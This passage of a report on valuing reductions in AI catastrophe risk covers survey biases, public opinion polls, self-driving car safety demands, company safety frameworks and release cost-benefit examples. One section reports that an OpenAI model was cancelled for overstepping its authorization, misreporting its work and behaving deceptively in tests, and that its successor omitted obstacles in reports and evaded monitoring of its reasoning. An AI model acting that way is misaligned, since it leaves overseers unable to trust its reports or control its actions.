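Respondents may also reject the risk they are told to assume. Suppose a survey describes a cut from 10 to 5 in 10,000, and someone would pay $60 for the programme but believes it would halve a risk of 100 in 10,000. They value each reduction of 1 in 10,000 at $1.20, but the analyst will record $12. Asking people what chance they had in mind with and without the programme can reveal this. Some will invent a number afterwards to justify their answer, so it is worth asking a random half of the sample before the valuation.

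Believing in a larger risk doesn't explain every high answer. In *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020) surveyed people about a plastics chemical, a herbicide and traces of medicines in water. Even those who were unsure whether they were exposed said they would pay "inordinately high" amounts. The researchers doubt that these amounts measure actual benefits.

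### Following the public or correcting it

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) imagines a town of 1,000 adults who believe that a natural substance in their water causes cancer. Each would truly pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world have found no sign of harm, and the town's environmental director has explained this repeatedly, but the residents don't trust officials. Portney asks whether the annual benefit of removing the substance is $1 million, zero or something in between.

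The case for $1 million is that the residents would pay the bill themselves. A director who refuses is overruling 1,000 adults about their own water and money, which may deepen the distrust that caused the problem. The public may care about things that experts leave out, such as who created a risk and whether anyone asked before imposing it. Differences in valuations also often reflect real preferences. An article from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, reports that smokers' wages implied a value of $26,000 per job injury, compared with $83,000 for non-smokers who wore seat belts. An agency that applied the average to both groups would ignore a real difference in how much they mind being hurt.

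Officials make mistakes as well. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, complains that American agencies have justified energy-efficiency rules by assuming that buyers irrationally ignore future savings, without strong evidence that they do. Cooper and colleagues make a related point about prospect theory, that it is bold to claim that a statistical model can identify voters' preferences better than the voters can.

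The argument for correcting the public's curve is that following it can lead to more deaths. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by moving the money it spent on 185 life-saving measures to the most cost-effective ones. Public misperception was only one possible cause of that waste, but the four-level survey shows how it could contribute. By the survey's stepwise values, cutting the chance of a disaster from 10 to 5 in 10,000 in one country was worth the same $15.6 billion as cutting it from 1 to 0 in 10,000 in another. If the disaster would kill 3.4 million people in either country, the first programme averts 1,700 expected deaths and the second 340. Because these values give extra weight to reaching zero, an international fund that could afford only one programme would have no reason to prefer the first, and could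 end up averting 1,360 fewer expected deaths.

Consent is also a weaker argument when someone else pays. In Portney's second version, a company put the substance in the water, and he asks whether a court should make the company pay $1 million a year in damages. The residents are as afraid as before, but the company never agreed to pay for removing something harmless.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two well-meaning directors. A populist director judges policies by the residents' beliefs, and a paternalistic one by the director's own. Both may decide to clean the water. The paternalist may do so because the residents' fear changes how they behave. Suppose each resident spends $400 a year on bottled water and would stop if the town built a treatment plant costing $300 a year per person. The paternalist expects no health benefit but builds the plant because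 it saves each resident $100 a year. If the plant cost $600, only the populist would build it.

Correcting for exaggerated fear therefore doesn't always lead to less regulation. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the policy change depends on how far apart the two sets of beliefs are, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Mistaken beliefs and unusual values

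The Happyville residents' values are ordinary, since most people would pay to avoid cancer. What they have wrong is a probability. An analyst can keep what people would pay per unit of risk and replace the reduction they believe in with the best estimate:

corrected WTP = stated WTP × (estimated reduction ÷ believed reduction)

Someone who would pay $60 for what they think is a cut of 50 units would pay $6 for a cut of 5. The formula holds only for small risks, where WTP should be nearly proportional to the size of the cut. In Happyville it gives a health benefit of zero, to which the analyst can add the saving on bottled water. If people dread cancer more than car crashes, or want to prevent a disaster that would kill a whole town at once, the formula does not change those values.

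Informing people is better than correcting them afterwards. *Informational Regulation of Consumer Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1986) surveyed almost 400 consumers and found that their precautions matched the level of risk on the warning label. Happyville is the hard case because informing its residents has already failed.

Portney also made his example easier by having all ten experts agree. Experts on AI risk disagree widely, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than a particular expert does has not made a mistake that an analyst can fix. The analyst should correct misreadings of the survey's numbers, but treat disagreement about the true risk as uncertainty and run the calculation for a range of probabilities.

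Probability weighting is harder to classify, because people may understand a number and still give it extra weight. The best reason to remove it is that it makes a danger's importance depend on how someone divides up the danger. With the median weights, ten 1-in-10,000 risks have a combined weight of 13%, while a single 1-in-1,000 risk has a weight of 3.6%. A developer could make nearly the same danger look almost four times smaller by reporting one total instead of ten parts.

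### A working rule

An analyst should keep a bend in the curve if it still appears when the survey uses clear pictures, when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and when people can revise their answers. The table applies this rule to the main cases.

| Cause of the bend | Evidence for it | Treatment in the main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Limited budgets | The curve flattens about as much as the utility formula predicts | Keep |
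| Dread, fairness or catastrophe aversion | People stand by it after seeing the expected deaths | Keep, and show its contribution separately |
| Scope insensitivity | WTP rises less than the benchmark, and a better picture brings it closer | Remove, using the answers given with the better picture |
| Premium for zero | The last unit has a much higher value from every baseline | Keep as a separate benefit if it survives rewording, otherwise remove |
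| Probability weighting | The same people overweight small chances in money gambles | Remove, showing a range of corrections |
| Disbelief | WTP follows people's own estimates of the risk | Rescale to the estimated reduction |
| Hypothetical bias | Stated payments exceed real ones for a similar product | Scale down, or remove any fixed sum |
| Protest | People object to the payer or the question | Exclude, showing the result with everyone included |

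The analyst should report the public's uncorrected curve beside the corrected one. In the four-level survey, a line of $10.47 a unit plus a $45 premium for reaching zero fitted the answers well. If the premium disappeared when researchers reworded the question, removing the whole risk would be worth about $39 billion to 260 million adults on their stated answers and $27 billion after the correction. A programme that cost $20 billion would pass the cost-benefit test on either figure. One that cost $30 billion would pass only with the premium, and the analyst should tell the decision-maker that the result depends on $12 billion that people attached to the word "zero".

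## What surveys show about the public's valuation of AI risk

No published survey seems to have asked people how much money they would give up for a lower chance of an AI disaster, or compared constant with non-linear valuations of releasing AI. Existing willingness-to-pay figures, such as those of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, are economists' calculations. Developers don't seem to have gathered the public's views either. In assessing one company, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators on how much risk to tolerate.

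Jones points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If this had removed the whole risk, each death averted would have cost about 13 times GDP per head, or a little over $1 million. The actual cost per death averted was higher because many people died anyway. It is also unclear how much of this loss people chose.

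For AI, the nearest evidence comes from surveys in which people trade risk against something other than money.

### Years of delay as a price

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) put explicit trade-offs to 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results:

- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
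- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Noetel, the survey's lead author, chairs Effective Altruism Australia and considers AI the most likely existential risk of the coming century, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Noetel* profile. He therefore has a stake in how people interpret the survey's results.

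Delaying AI postpones its benefits, so the first two answers give a rough sense of how much respondents value reducing the risk. Jones's model of growth and extinction provides a benchmark. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year but could cause extinction at launch, and waiting would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 0.5%. The table shows the longest delay a planner would accept, using Jones's values for life and discounting.

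| γ | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 20 years | 7 years |
| 2 | No limit | 8 years |

With γ = 2 and no medical gains, the planner would rather never launch than launch at a 5% risk, and so would readily accept a 50-year delay. The majority's answer is therefore consistent with a fairly high curvature of utility, if people expect AI to make them richer without making them live much longer. If AI would double life expectancy, none of these planners would wait even ten years. Respondents who expect that gain but still favor the delay would have to be counting something that the model leaves out, such as concern for later generations or catastrophe aversion.

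A simpler explanation is that many people may not see a delay as a loss. Almost two-thirds of Australians think AI is moving too fast, according to *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) by the Safe AI Campaign, a group that campaigns for regulation. Someone who wants slower development anyway would accept a 50-year delay even if it did not reduce risk. Before using the length of delay people accept as a measure of how much they value reducing risk, researchers would have to ask how they feel about a delay that has no effect on safety.

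SARA's delay results also concern a single reduction in risk, from 5% to 0.5%. Asking about longer delays shows how many people think that reduction is worth the wait, but the answers would look the same whether the value per percentage point was constant, falling or rising. A second group could be offered a cut half as large, from 5% to 2.75%. If each percentage point is worth the same and each year of delay is equally bad, the median person should accept half as long a wait. If people accepted nearly the same wait for both cuts, that would suggest either diminishing value or scope insensitivity, and the tests in the previous section could help to distinguish them.

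The third result is harder to explain with ordinary preferences. Someone with 40 years left who would gain 20 more should accept a risk of death of up to 33% if all years count equally. Discounting future years at 3% lowers that to about 16%. A person would have to discount at about 11% a year to refuse a 1% risk for the extra years alone. Half the sample refused that risk even though the offer also included solving climate change.

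Some of those who refused probably rejected the idea of trading lives for benefits, as people did when Viscusi and his co-authors asked about more dangerous insecticides. Others may have cared about humanity's survival, doubted that the benefits would arrive, or wanted the risk to be zero. A follow-up question about a risk of 1 in 10,000 would help distinguish people who object to the trade itself from those who want a large benefit in return for risk. The second group should start to accept once the risk is low enough, while the first would keep refusing.

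### The aviation standard and the factor of 4,000

The headlines instead reported that 94% of SARA's respondents expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel says expert forecasts put AI's risk at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's. His article compares the present danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people aboard each, that would be around 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the roughly 150 who die on commercial flights.

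The article doesn't set out where the 600,000 comes from, but its range of 2% to 12% for catastrophe by 2100 matches a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. Those figures lead to almost the same ratio:

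1. Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion people = 30 million expected deaths.
2. A catastrophe short of extinction that kills a tenth of humanity: 1.75% × 800 million = 14 million.
3. Spread over 75 years, the total of 44 million is about 590,000 a year.
4. Divided by 150, that is about 3,900.

The AI experts in the tournament gave 12% and 3%. The same steps give about 28,000 times the aviation figure, and Noetel reports 30,000. Because both numbers match, this reconstruction is likely correct, though not certain.

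If it is right, the factor of 4,000 depends on a constant value per death, which makes a small chance of killing billions equal to a steady toll of plane crashes with the same expected deaths. If all 150 aviation deaths happened in one crash, the power function for catastrophe aversion with an exponent of 1.2 would raise the ratio from about 4,000 to about 120,000. Rheinberger's estimate of 0.84, from road safety, would lower it to about 260. Anyone who cites the 4,000 as a measure of how far AI falls short of public expectations is therefore assuming that a death counts the same in a large disaster as in a small one.

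The choice of aviation as the comparison also matters. Roads kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so on the same forecasts AI is about half as dangerous as road traffic. Neither comparison is wrong, but flying is one of the safest things people do, so respondents asked to compare AI with it are likely to demand a high level of safety.

People who say they want AI to be as safe as aviation give up nothing to get that safety, so their answers don't measure how much they value it. Such answers are closer to the limits that regulators set on accidents at chemical plants, which also take no account of benefits. It is also unclear what the limit would apply to, because aviation's figure of 1 in 30 million is the risk of death per flight, and an AI model has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The standard would differ depending on whether the limit applied to a conversation, a year of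 use or the release of a new model.

The respondents' other answers suggest that many of them didn't mean the standard literally. If the half who did not refuse the 1% risk would have accepted it, at least 44% of the sample both wanted AI to be as safe as flying and would take a risk 300,000 times that of a flight for a large enough benefit. These answers could be consistent if people pictured everyday AI products in one question and a world-changing technology in the other. But the mismatch means an analyst can't use the 94% in a cost-benefit calculation, with either a constant value or a curve.

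### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between two goals that both sound desirable. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and read a short account of the benefits and risks before each set of three.

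The proposals differed in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. The study was a conjoint experiment, a method closely related to the discrete choice experiment. It measures how much each feature adds to the chance that people choose a proposal.

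Proposals that aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those that aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. This figure understates the preference for safety when the two goals conflicted, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43% of the pairs, which pulls the average towards an even split. When the goals differed, people clearly preferred safety, choosing it about 60% of the time, but they still chose innovation about 40% of the time.

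The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India and not statistically significant in China. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more. Left-right ideology made no difference.

These patterns are indirect evidence about the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is above 1, Jones's model predicts that richer people accept less risk. The comparison between countries mostly fits this prediction, since the three richest had the strongest preference for safety. But within countries, respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less than others did. They may expect a larger share of AI's profits or feel better protected from its harms, so this result doesn't refute the model. It suggests that estimating γ from attitudes to AI would first require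 knowing what each group expects to gain.

The experiment cannot show whether the value of risk reduction is linear. It gives no probability for "people's safety against AI harms" and no amount for innovation. Even with numbers, two levels for each feature would be too few to detect non-linearity. The proposals also have no cost, so nobody can convert the 12 points into dollars. A future version could keep the format and replace the two goals with four levels of risk and four lengths of delay.

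### Forced choices about regulation

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute favours stronger oversight of AI and wrote the questions itself. It recruited people from opt-in online panels, weighted the answers to match the electorate, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. The central questions made people choose between two policies:

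| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

In the first three rows, standards consistently rank first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last. This ranking is useful for checking for misranking because it comes from the people affected. But it only reflects how many people prefer each option, and a cost-benefit analyst also needs to know how strongly they prefer it. If 60 people would each pay $10 for a ban and 40 would each pay $100 to avoid it, the majority favours the ban, but net willingness to pay is $3,400 against it.

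The wording also somewhat favoured standards. The standards option listed dangers the rules would prevent, including bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection and mentioned drawbacks such as slower innovation. But respondents did not have to say how much delay they would accept, so a voter who would accept one month for safety testing gives the same answer as one who would accept ten years.

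The institute's own results depend heavily on the question. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. Support was higher for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (86%) and for not building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it (82%). But those questions only asked people to agree or disagree, and an off switch is hard to oppose when no cost is attached.

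Support for banning local data centres depends on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres without AI rules, 57% preferred a ban, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. These answers are consistent, since many people rank the rules first, the ban second and no rules last. A pollster who asked only the first question could report that most Americans want to ban data centres.

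Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. This age pattern is more surprising, because in Bostrom's model older people should be more impatient for AI. Their concern suggests that few of them are weighing a much longer life against the risk, or that they don't expect one.

In a poll three months earlier by the nonprofit Fathom, 40% of respondents were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, found 18% excited and 56% concerned. The two samples differed, and the institute offered "totally neutral" where Fathom recorded mixed feelings, so much of the gap may come from the format. Gallup and Caridi-Doyle, whose survey for RAND covered 2,000 American adults, also found broad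 support for rules or oversight, so the direction of public opinion is well established. None of these polls specifies an amount of risk, so more polls like them would not show whether people value the tenth unit of safety as much as the first.

### How heavily risk weighs against benefit

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared how 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts judged 71 short statements about what AI might do, in areas from health care and art to warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each possibility was, and how positive or negative it was overall.

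The experts saw lower risks and larger benefits than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. A point of risk counted about half as much as a point of benefit in the public's overall judgements, and about a third as much in the experts'. So if an AI application became ten points riskier, it would need about five more points of benefit to seem as good as before to the public, and just over three to the experts.

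This survey's finding that benefits weigh more than risks is compatible with the other surveys, because most of its 71 statements concern everyday uses, in which nobody expects mass death, and its weights apply to points on a rating scale. The same person can give risk a low weight per point and still oppose an application because its risk score is very high. The weights can't be converted into a VSL, because no one knows how many deaths a point represents.

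A model with one fixed weight for risk assumes that every point on the risk scale matters equally, so it can't show whether the weight rises as the risk gets larger. Adding a term for the square of the risk rating would test this. Even then, a curve might only mean that people use the rating scale unevenly. For example, they may rate one application 80 and another 40 even though the first seems ten times as dangerous to them.

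*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked respondents to rate the risks of using generative AI in legal disputes on five-point scales. The average rating was 3.02 for severity and 3.62 for magnitude, meaning how many people the risks would affect. The study also examined what predicts whether people accept the risk, and asked them to explain their trade-offs in their own words. Separate ratings could help distinguish fear of a widespread harm from fear of a serious one, which matters for catastrophe aversion. But the legal scenario does not involve a catastrophe, and respondents gave no probabilities.

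### How safe self-driving cars must be

Research on self-driving cars comes closest to quantifying the demand for AI safety, because the harm is familiar and human drivers provide a baseline. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They gave different groups different rates of traffic deaths, for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept them.

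For instance, if half of people accept human driving at 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, half would accept self-driving cars only at 2 to 2.5 deaths. An analyst could interpret this as a higher value for preventing each death. With a VSL of $10 million for ordinary crashes, a death caused by a self-driving car would count for $40 million to $50 million. The value per death would still be constant within each type of hazard but would differ between types, as with the higher value some agencies have proposed for cancer deaths.

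Liu and his co-authors varied the size of the risk and found that the share of people who accepted it rose roughly with the logarithm of the reduction, so each tenfold cut led about the same number of additional people to accept it. Going from 100 deaths to 10 raised acceptance about as much as going from 10 to 1, although it saved ten times as many lives.

The public's acceptance of risk can follow a logarithmic curve even if each person values risk linearly. Suppose everyone has a constant value of $10 million per life, but people differ in how useful they find the car. Someone who would gain $1,000 from it accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, someone who would gain $100 accepts 1 in 100,000, and someone who would gain $10 accepts 1 in a million. If these groups are equally large, each tenfold cut in risk adds the same number of people who accept the car, which produces a logarithmic curve.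 To tell whether individuals value risk linearly or logarithmically, researchers need several answers from each person or a measure of what each would gain.

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan investigated why the demands are so high. Across three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in total, they found two main causes. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which most drivers believe they are safer than most other drivers. Both were hard to change, and the researchers warn that they could substantially delay self-driving cars that would save lives.

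The two effects multiply. Suppose a woman thinks she is half as likely to crash as the average driver, and wants a machine to be twice as safe as herself before she hands over control. She will demand a car four times as safe as the average driver. If she is in fact an average driver, one of those factors of two comes from a mistaken belief, which an analyst should correct like any other mistaken belief about a risk. The other may be a real preference, for example because she minds more about a death she could do nothing to prevent.

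Strict safety demands can also lead to more deaths when the alternative is dangerous. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars were twice as safe as human drivers and could take over a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. Waiting five years for cars that are five times as safe would therefore result in about 10,000 more deaths. The safer cars would then prevent about 1,200 more deaths a year than the earlier ones, so they would need about eight years to make up for the delay.

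The factor of four or five is hard to apply to a frontier model. People can usually choose not to ride in a self-driving car, although other road users can't avoid it, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that criminals create with an AI model. Car crashes also kill a few people at a time, so the studies don't measure aversion to catastrophes. Finally, the worst AI disasters have no record of human performance that the factor could multiply. The closest equivalent is the chance that the same disaster would happen without the model, and experts disagree about that chance.

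## Using the valuation in a decision to release a frontier model

Developers decide whether to release a frontier model mainly by testing what it can do. Few publish an estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm, and fewer still compare that harm with the benefits. A cost-benefit analysis of a release therefore needs estimates that the companies' procedures don't provide.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

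A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. A model might cross one if it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts this with a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk but only a proxy for it, because the danger also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

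*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of a limit on risk. Meta's 2025 framework uses them to trigger a halt to a release or to development. Anthropic and OpenAI require stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. A few passages mention benefits. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic's 2025 policy weighs risks against benefits in defining its deployment standards. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by 2026, so the 2025 wording may not reflect its current practice.

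*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the written policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score is 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, is 34%. All 12 score below 25% on stating a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Companies may do more in practice than they write down, but outsiders can't compare an unwritten tolerance with what the public would accept. As the previous section noted, the same study found no sign that one of the companies had asked the public.

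The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk, leave a safety margin and give their reasons for going ahead. The margin must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. But the code lets companies describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a probability and a sum in euros, so they can comply without producing a figure that an analyst could multiply by a value per life.

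California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. That is a tenth of the $10 million this report's examples use as the value of one statistical life, and far too little to affect a decision about a model worth billions.

### OpenAI's decisions in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. A limited number of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days, according to the Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (Стандарт). The model refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). OpenAI planned to relax these limits gradually for vetted security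 specialists.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests.

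OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which OpenAI rates the model Critical for cyber capability and High for biological and chemical capability. The model is the first OpenAI has released externally that reaches High for AI self-improvement. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

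OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra even though both had reached its top cyber level, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. When a model crossed the threshold, OpenAI added safeguards and then had to judge whether the remaining risk was worth taking. It may have judged well, since GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than the versions before and after it, and OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6.2 are its strongest yet. But OpenAI explained the cancellation by saying the model had missed a standard, and didn't compare the harm avoided with the benefits lost over those seven weeks. Outsiders can't tell how far short of the standard a model may fall before OpenAI holds it back.

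Restrictions can also reduce safety. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new cyber safeguards may hinder some research into software vulnerabilities. If that research would have prevented attacks, an analyst should subtract the lost protection from the benefit of the safeguards.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. Tse and colleagues tell developers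 to weigh the added risk of open release against the added benefit, but they give no method for doing so.

### Three ways to release one model

The following example uses invented numbers and a VSL of $10 million. A developer can release a model now, release it in stages, or delay it for a year to do more safety work. The separate deaths come from unconnected accidents and crimes. The disaster is a single event that kills a million people. All figures are relative to never releasing the model, which has a net benefit of zero.

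| Option | Benefit | Separate deaths | Chance of the disaster | Net benefit, constant value | Net benefit, disaster counted as n^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $200 billion | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | $194.0 billion | $179.2 billion |
| Staged release | $195 billion | 400 | 1 in 50,000 | $190.8 billion | $187.8 billion |
| One-year delay | $150 billion | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | $146.9 billion | $145.4 billion |

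If the model is released immediately, the 500 separate deaths cost $5 billion. The disaster adds 100 expected deaths, which cost $1 billion at a constant value. The power function for catastrophe aversion, with an exponent of 1.2, counts each death in the disaster as about 16 separate deaths. This raises the cost of the disaster to almost $16 billion and makes staged release the best option.

To find where the ranking changes, let w be the weight on each death in the disaster. Staging gives up $5 billion of benefits. In return it prevents 100 separate deaths, worth $1 billion, and 80 expected deaths in the disaster, worth $0.8 billion × w. Staged release is therefore better when

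0.8 × w > 4

or when w is above 5. Since w is 1,000,000^(a−1), that means an exponent a above about 1.12. The delay would overtake staged release only at an exponent of 1.44, when one death in the disaster counts as much as 440 separate deaths.

No survey has measured this exponent for AI disasters. An analyst who picks 1 or 1.2 in effect decides which option ranks first, so it is better to report that the ranking changes at 1.12 and let the decision-maker see how much the ranking depends on the exponent.

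The other kinds of non-linearity matter less here, except for who gets the benefits. If the deaths were all among 330 million Americans, immediate release would add less than 2 in a million to each person's risk, so household budgets would hardly limit what people would pay to avoid it. None of the three options eliminates the risk, so a premium for reaching zero doesn't change their ranking. Under a constant value, immediate release leads by $3.2 billion. If the benefits go to people with twice the median income and the risk falls on people at the median, a γ of 1.3 cuts that lead to about $0.2 billion, and staged release comes out ahead once γ is above about 1.47.

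### Uncertain probabilities compared with curvature

The chances of disaster in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows the net benefits if all three are ten times lower or higher.

| Chances of disaster | Exponent | Release now | Staged release | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 1 | $194.9 billion | $191.0 billion | $147.0 billion |
| Ten times lower | 1.2 | $193.4 billion | $190.7 billion | $146.8 billion |
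| Ten times higher | 1 | $185.0 billion | $189.0 billion | $146.0 billion |
| Ten times higher | 1.2 | $36.5 billion | $159.3 billion | $131.2 billion |

In each of these rows, the probability determines whether immediate or staged release ranks first, whichever exponent the analyst uses. Multiplying the probability by ten has the same effect on the ranking as raising the exponent by 0.33 when 1,000 people die, 0.17 when a million die and 0.11 when a billion die. The choice of exponent therefore matters most for the largest disasters, where the probabilities are also hardest to estimate.

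Tenfold errors are realistic. In the 2023 forecasting tournament discussed in the previous section, the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Uncertainty about the probability also changes the best single estimate of it. Suppose the analyst thinks the chances in the example are equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. The average chance is then 3.7 times the middle estimate. Immediate release still ranks first under a constant value, but only by about $1 billion, and the ranking changes at an exponent of 1.02. An analyst who used the middle estimate would put that point at 1.12 and think the result much more robust than it is.

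The assumption that staging cuts the chance of disaster by 80% is also weak. With an exponent of 1.2, staged release ranks first only if the cut is at least 25%. Whether a few months of restricted access achieves a cut that large depends on how people use the time.

### Early access for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models one use of that time. A laboratory has a new model that is good at finding software flaws. It can release the model to everyone, withhold it, or give it first to defenders, such as software companies, and to the public some weeks later. The laboratory commits to a plan, and then an attacker races to exploit the flaws before a defender repairs them.

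The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, so a step with a 31% chance takes an average of 3.2 weeks (1 ÷ 0.31). The table adds up these averages using the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

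| Who has which model | Attacker's time to a working exploit | Defender's time to a tested patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 12.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 9.2 weeks |

If both sides get the stronger model, the attacker speeds up more than the defender and users still take nine weeks to install the patch, but giving it to the defender alone puts the defender ahead. In the full model, the best plan is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access to Mythos Preview. This makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than a public release would. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of the models' abilities, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the model.

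Anthropic did something similar when it gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that early access can help defenders, though it doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited.

The case for early access is stronger than the case for 168 days. The best period halves to 84 days if there is one flaw instead of two. The success rates come from five expert personas that all ran on the same language model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experts. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on the cost of delay and set it at 5% of the damage that one fully exposed flaw does in a week. In the three-option example, a year's delay costs about $1 billion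 a week, and 5% would be right only if a single flaw did about $19 billion of damage a week. But a model that finds hundreds of flaws could justify a long wait even if each did much less damage.

The paper measures harm linearly, by adding up the damage from each attack. A public that minded one huge cyberattack more than many small ones would want a longer period of early access if this reduced the chance of the huge attack.

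### Objections to using such an analysis

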